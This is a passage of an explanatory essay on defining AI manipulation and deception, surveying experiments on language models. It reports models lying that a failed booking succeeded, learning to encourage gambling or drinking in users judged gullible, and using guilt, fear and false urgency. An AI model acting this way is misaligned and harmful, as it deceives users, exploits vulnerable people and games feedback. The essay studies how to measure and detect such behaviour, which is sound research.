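2. T believes the proposition, and it is false; and
3. S does not believe it.

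They illustrate this with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat. T sees what S does and then attacks or holds back. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one. S earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S then earns 2 by defending, but would earn only 1 by retreating, because T would attack.

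A weak S meets all three conditions. S defends in order to prevent an attack, because if T were never going to attack, S would retreat and collect the extra 1. T acts as though S were strong and would attack if it knew S was weak. S behaves the same way whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test S does not believe that it is strong.

The conditions exclude honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly believes a ball was in does not deceive the player by calling it in. A submarine commander who sends the correct location of a minefield does not deceive the recipient if noise garbles the message.

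Ward and colleagues base their definition of deception on one by the philosopher Thomas Carson and do not cite Rudinow. Their formal definition resembles the first alternative in Rudinow's, but it has no condition about changing the target's goals. The man at the fork therefore deceives the travellers under their definition but does not manipulate them under Rudinow's.

Defining deception separately from influence can help developers prevent deception without preventing honest influence. One way to stop a system from deceiving people is to remove the influence of its decisions on theirs during training. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) note that this also prevents the system from teaching or honestly persuading anyone. When they tried this method in a game where S could earn points only by influencing T's guess at a number, S learned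 nothing useful. They then used a "shield", which checks each new policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones, and S learned the best honest policy. A similar shield against playing on people's weaknesses would need a formal definition of playing on weaknesses.

### Does playing on a weakness require a flawed target?

T makes no mistake in the war game. S always defends, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend, and holding back is right nine times out of ten. Under the definition, S can therefore deceive a perfectly rational opponent.

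A customer who always chooses the best option given what she knows has no weakness for a seller to play on. The seller can change her choice only by changing her information or by changing what the options are worth to her. Giving her true information is rational persuasion, giving her false information is deception, and changing what the options are worth means making an offer or a threat. To model playing on a weakness, we need a customer whose decision rule sometimes goes against her own judgement, such as one who buys whatever a friendly voice recommends when she is lonely. We could then say that the seller plays on her weakness if the same words would not have changed her choice without it.

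Rudinow's definition, though, only requires the manipulator to suppose that the weakness exists, so the seller's model of the customer must include the flaw, but the customer need not have it.

The admitting officer's decision rule has no such flaw. If his difficult position counts as a weakness, then the human who gives in to the vaccine threat also has a weakness, which is another reason to say that Smith manipulated only the policemen.

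A flaw can also be hard to tell from a preference. If the lonely customer is paying partly for companionship, her purchase may be rational. We need other evidence of what she wants, such as what she says on a calmer day. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that a social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its platform next month.

### A sales assistant and four tactics

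Suppose an AI sales assistant earns 1 for each sale of a product that costs the user 10 more than it is worth to them. The user had no plans to buy it, and an honest description would not persuade them. The table compares four tactics, assuming each one works. It uses the behavioural readings of "attempt" and "suppose". "DeepMind definition" means the one by Kenton and colleagues.

| Tactic | How the user responds | Rudinow | DeepMind definition | Manipulation incentive | Formal deception |
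|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) The assistant always claims that only one is left, whatever the stock | Takes scarcity as a sign of quality, buys, and loses 10 | Yes: deception | Yes: faulty belief | Yes | Yes |
| (ii) It makes true remarks, timed for when the user is lonely | Buys against their own judgement to keep the conversation going, and loses 10 | Yes: supposed weakness | Yes: bypassed deliberation | Yes | No |
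| (iii) It does the same for a product worth 10 more than its price | Buys for the same reason, and gains 10 | Yes: supposed weakness | Yes: bypassed deliberation | No | No |
| (iv) It sincerely threatens to delete all the user's family photographs | Buys, as almost anyone would, and loses 10 | No: coercion | Yes: pressure | Yes | No |

Cases (ii) and (iii) differ only in what the product is worth, which matters under Ward's definition but not under Rudinow's or Kenton and colleagues'. Someone who wants to protect users' money might prefer Ward's verdict on (iii), while someone who objects to exploiting loneliness, even for the user's own good, would prefer Rudinow's. Ward's framework assumes that the other players respond optimally, so to apply it to case (ii) we have to treat the lonely user's response as a fixed part of the environment.

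The verdict on (i) depends on the user having no prior plans to buy. If they had already decided to buy the product that month and the lie only made them hurry, Rudinow could say that the assistant exploited an existing goal, as the man at the fork did. The other three verdicts would stay the same as long as the lie still caused a sale that left the user worse off.

The definitions also differ if the user refuses to buy. Rudinow would still call the first three cases attempts at manipulation. Under the DeepMind definition, none of the four would be manipulation, because the assistant gains nothing from the user's response. The lie about stock would not meet that framework's formal definition of deception either, even if the user believed it, because a belief counts there only if it affects what the person does.

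## How experiments on language models measure manipulation

Some researchers measure a language model's attempts to manipulate people by counting guilt trips, false promises and similar tactics in what it writes. Others measure its effects by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation with it. Rudinow defined attempts to manipulate, so the first measure fits his definition more closely. A change in belief does not show that the model manipulated anyone, because good arguments also change beliefs.

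### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two nutritional supplements. About a third of them talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and instructions not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

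Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Those two methods resemble the two halves of Rudinow's definition, but the researchers do not cite him. They build on a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, and on Noggle and Susser.

They looked for eight tactics, which they call cues. The table sorts the cues by the half of Rudinow's definition that each fits best.

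| Cue | What the model does | Half of Rudinow's definition |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Offers a reward that it cannot ensure and that is very unlikely to arrive | Deception |
| Doubt in the environment | Makes the person distrust information from other people, the news or institutions | Deception, if the model has no grounds for the doubt |
| Appeals to guilt | Makes the person feel that they have acted badly, or will do so by not acting | Weakness |
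| Social conformity pressure | Presses the person to follow the norms of a group | Weakness |
| False urgency or scarcity | Hurries the person with a deadline or a shortage | Both |
| Appeals to fear | Exaggerates real dangers or invents new ones | Both |
| Doubt in the person's own perception | Questions their memory, abilities or point of view | Both |
| Othering and maligning | Unfairly blames or disparages another group | Both |

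False urgency belongs to both halves because an invented deadline is a lie that works by making people afraid of missing out. The sorting is approximate because the cue definitions describe what the model does but not what it assumes about the listener. The same words can play on someone's guilt or give them a reason to act, as when the father tells his daughter about his lonely evenings.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, uses an even broader list of four categories of manipulation. One category is appeals to moral or communal benefit, though many such appeals simply give people a reason to act.

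Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for cues in the policy conversations. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had instructions to win the person over but none to manipulate. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. In separate conversations with simulated participants, a model whose only task was to help them decide produced cues in 1.9% of its responses.

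The automated judge matched experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of these responses, experts hardly agreed with the judge and agreed even less with lay raters. The cue rates are therefore better suited to comparing the two models than to giving exact counts.

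### Whether the tactics change minds

Gemini had its largest effects on investment choices. Among people who initially preferred the fund that the researchers wanted them to leave, 65% switched after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate, compared with 62% for the model with only a goal and 35% for the cards. On public policy, both versions of the model roughly doubled the odds that an opponent would change sides, compared with the cards. On supplements, only the model with instructions to manipulate changed people's preferences more than the cards did.

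The investment result fits Rudinow's definition least well. The researchers asked participants to divide their money to make the most profit over five years. A model that lied about a fund would mislead them about how to reach a goal they already had, like the man at the fork who sends travellers to Minsk. The policy conversations fit better because the model was trying to make people want something they had opposed.

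Using more cues did not reliably go with larger changes. In the policy experiment, the model instructed to manipulate used cues more than three times as often as the other model, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or signed a petition. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show smaller changes, while those with maligning or doubt about the environment tended to show larger ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

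In the other two domains, explicit instructions to manipulate sometimes did help, making people more likely to strengthen an existing preference for a fund and to switch supplements. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused these effects. They call their measure of effects "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments also contribute to it.

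Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested the link between tactics and effects more directly. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In most conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, harmful or beneficial, and told it to use manipulative tactics. They then scored the conversations with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and that correlation was weak (0.137). The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict each person's change of belief, and its predictions correlated more strongly with the real changes (0.46).

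Shen and colleagues also take their definition from Noggle and Susser and do not cite Rudinow, but their result is what we would expect from his definition. Someone who sees through a guilt trip is still the target of attempted manipulation. A detector can therefore correctly label a conversation manipulative even if nobody changed their mind, but a developer can't use the detector to estimate how much the model influenced people.

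In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when people know about the manipulation. They had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and revealed the aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

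This supports the idea behind the covert influence account, that an influence works largely because it is hidden. It does not show that manipulation has to be hidden, because the model attempted the same thing in both groups. The interface also revealed the tactics and the harmful aim together, so people may have resisted mainly because they learned that the adviser was working against them. In preliminary interviews, many participants had noticed the manipulation by themselves, and Smith and colleagues made the model subtler for the main experiment, which therefore did not test open manipulation of the kind that Jones's wife practises.

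### Learning which users will give in

In these experiments, researchers told the models to influence people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether manipulation could also arise from training a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

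Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then removed from the training data any conversations that another model judged harmful. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. On Rudinow's definition, this second tactic is the clearer case of attempted manipulation, because it was a way of changing what users wanted while hiding the tool's failure, whereas the lie left their travel plans as they were.

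The most important result for the second half of Rudinow's definition comes from a scenario in which Williams and colleagues had a chatbot act as a therapist for two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit such as gambling or heavy drinking, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot could also read notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

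This selective targeting is close to playing on a supposed weakness. The model uses a harmful tactic on users whose notes suggest they will give in to it, and not on others. The researchers illustrate this with two users who differ only in their character traits. Under the behavioural reading of belief that Ward and colleagues use, one could say that the model supposes that the user it targets is weak.

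The model can also be wrong about which users are gameable. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups the same opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. The 20% would still count as attempts at manipulation under Rudinow's definition, because the manipulator only has to believe that the weakness exists.

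It is less clear whether the model also changes users' goals. Many users in this scenario already want to indulge the habit and are looking for permission. But one is a 49-year-old manager who has been trying to stop smoking for years, and encouraging him to keep smoking would weaken that goal.

Williams and colleagues do not cite Rudinow. They study what they call feedback gaming, in which a system gets good ratings by harmful means. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies to measure attempts at manipulation, and used the simulated ratings to measure its effects. Real users might not reward the same behaviour, though the 2% result suggests that a system could learn it even if only a small minority did.

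### Scoring fifteen strategies

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, compared 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios cover emotional support, decisions about unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. Yue and colleagues define manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation. They credit this to Carroll and colleagues and do not cite Rudinow. They divide manipulation into 15 strategies:

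- **Information:** fabricating facts, faking authority, sticking to a refuted claim, denying the user's experience, blurring concepts, and blaming the user for an outside problem.
- **Emotion:** confirming the user's mistakes, winning trust through flattery, false urgency, creating dependence, and emotional blackmail.
- **Strategy:** bluffing, making sham concessions, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral.

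The information and strategy groups mostly match deception, and the emotion group mostly matches playing on a weakness. Emotional blackmail is often open, so it doesn't fit well with a definition that requires secrecy.

Each model received a hidden goal, a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and an instruction never to mention the goal. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then read the model's replies and private reasoning, and scored each of 15 strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 was in the lower group, even though its general ability was similar to that of the four higher-scoring models. No model stuck to a refuted claim or denied the user's experience.

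These scores partly reflect the instructions. A model that obeys the order to hide its goal can easily count as pretending to be neutral, which was one of the three most common strategies. The judge was also told to give points for even one extra sympathetic sentence if the model had planned it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how models carry out a manipulative assignment than of how they would behave without one. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its score fell by 1.41 points for creating dependence and by 1.03 points for emotional blackmail.

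Yue and colleagues also measured effects, by scoring how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement. This score correlated at −0.89 with the total manipulation score, whereas Shen and colleagues' experiment on real people found almost no correlation between tactics and belief change. The difference is not surprising, because the same judge gave both of Yue and colleagues' scores in a single answer, and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model targeted a weakness.

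### What a transcript leaves out

People disagree about whether a conversation is manipulative even when they have the same transcript and definitions. Yue and colleagues trained 14 annotators, some of whom gave total scores ranging from 0 to 120. After adjusting for each annotator's habits, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.459 between the human scores and the AI judge's.

People also disagree over whether manipulation has to cause harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They consider an attempt to manipulate someone harmful in itself, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. Rudinow's definition doesn't require harm, so it could be used to identify such attempts but not to decide which of them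 a law should forbid.

Deception is the easier half of Rudinow's definition to detect. In the booking scenario, researchers can see in the records that the tool returned an error and that the model then told the user the booking had succeeded. For other false statements, they also need evidence that the model did not believe what it wrote.

A transcript rarely shows what the model took the user's weakness to be. If the model writes "your family will be so disappointed", it may be relying on the user's guilt, or it may be repeating a common phrase from arguments about families. CogManip avoids this problem by telling the model about the weakness in advance. The model's private reasoning can also help, but it may not reflect how the model chose its reply. Williams and colleagues found that their model nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

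A more direct test would change only the information the model is given about the user. Researchers could tell it in one conversation that the user feels guilty easily, and in another that the user does not, and then compare how often it appeals to guilt. This would measure attempts at manipulation even if no real person gave in.

Such a test would need a further control. In another follow-up, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the groups, and the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red. It may have treated liking red as a sign that someone would give in, or it may have just learned a rule about red. To find out, researchers could tell the model that a user likes red but is hard to influence. If it still encouraged that user, there would be little reason to think it was playing on a supposed weakness.
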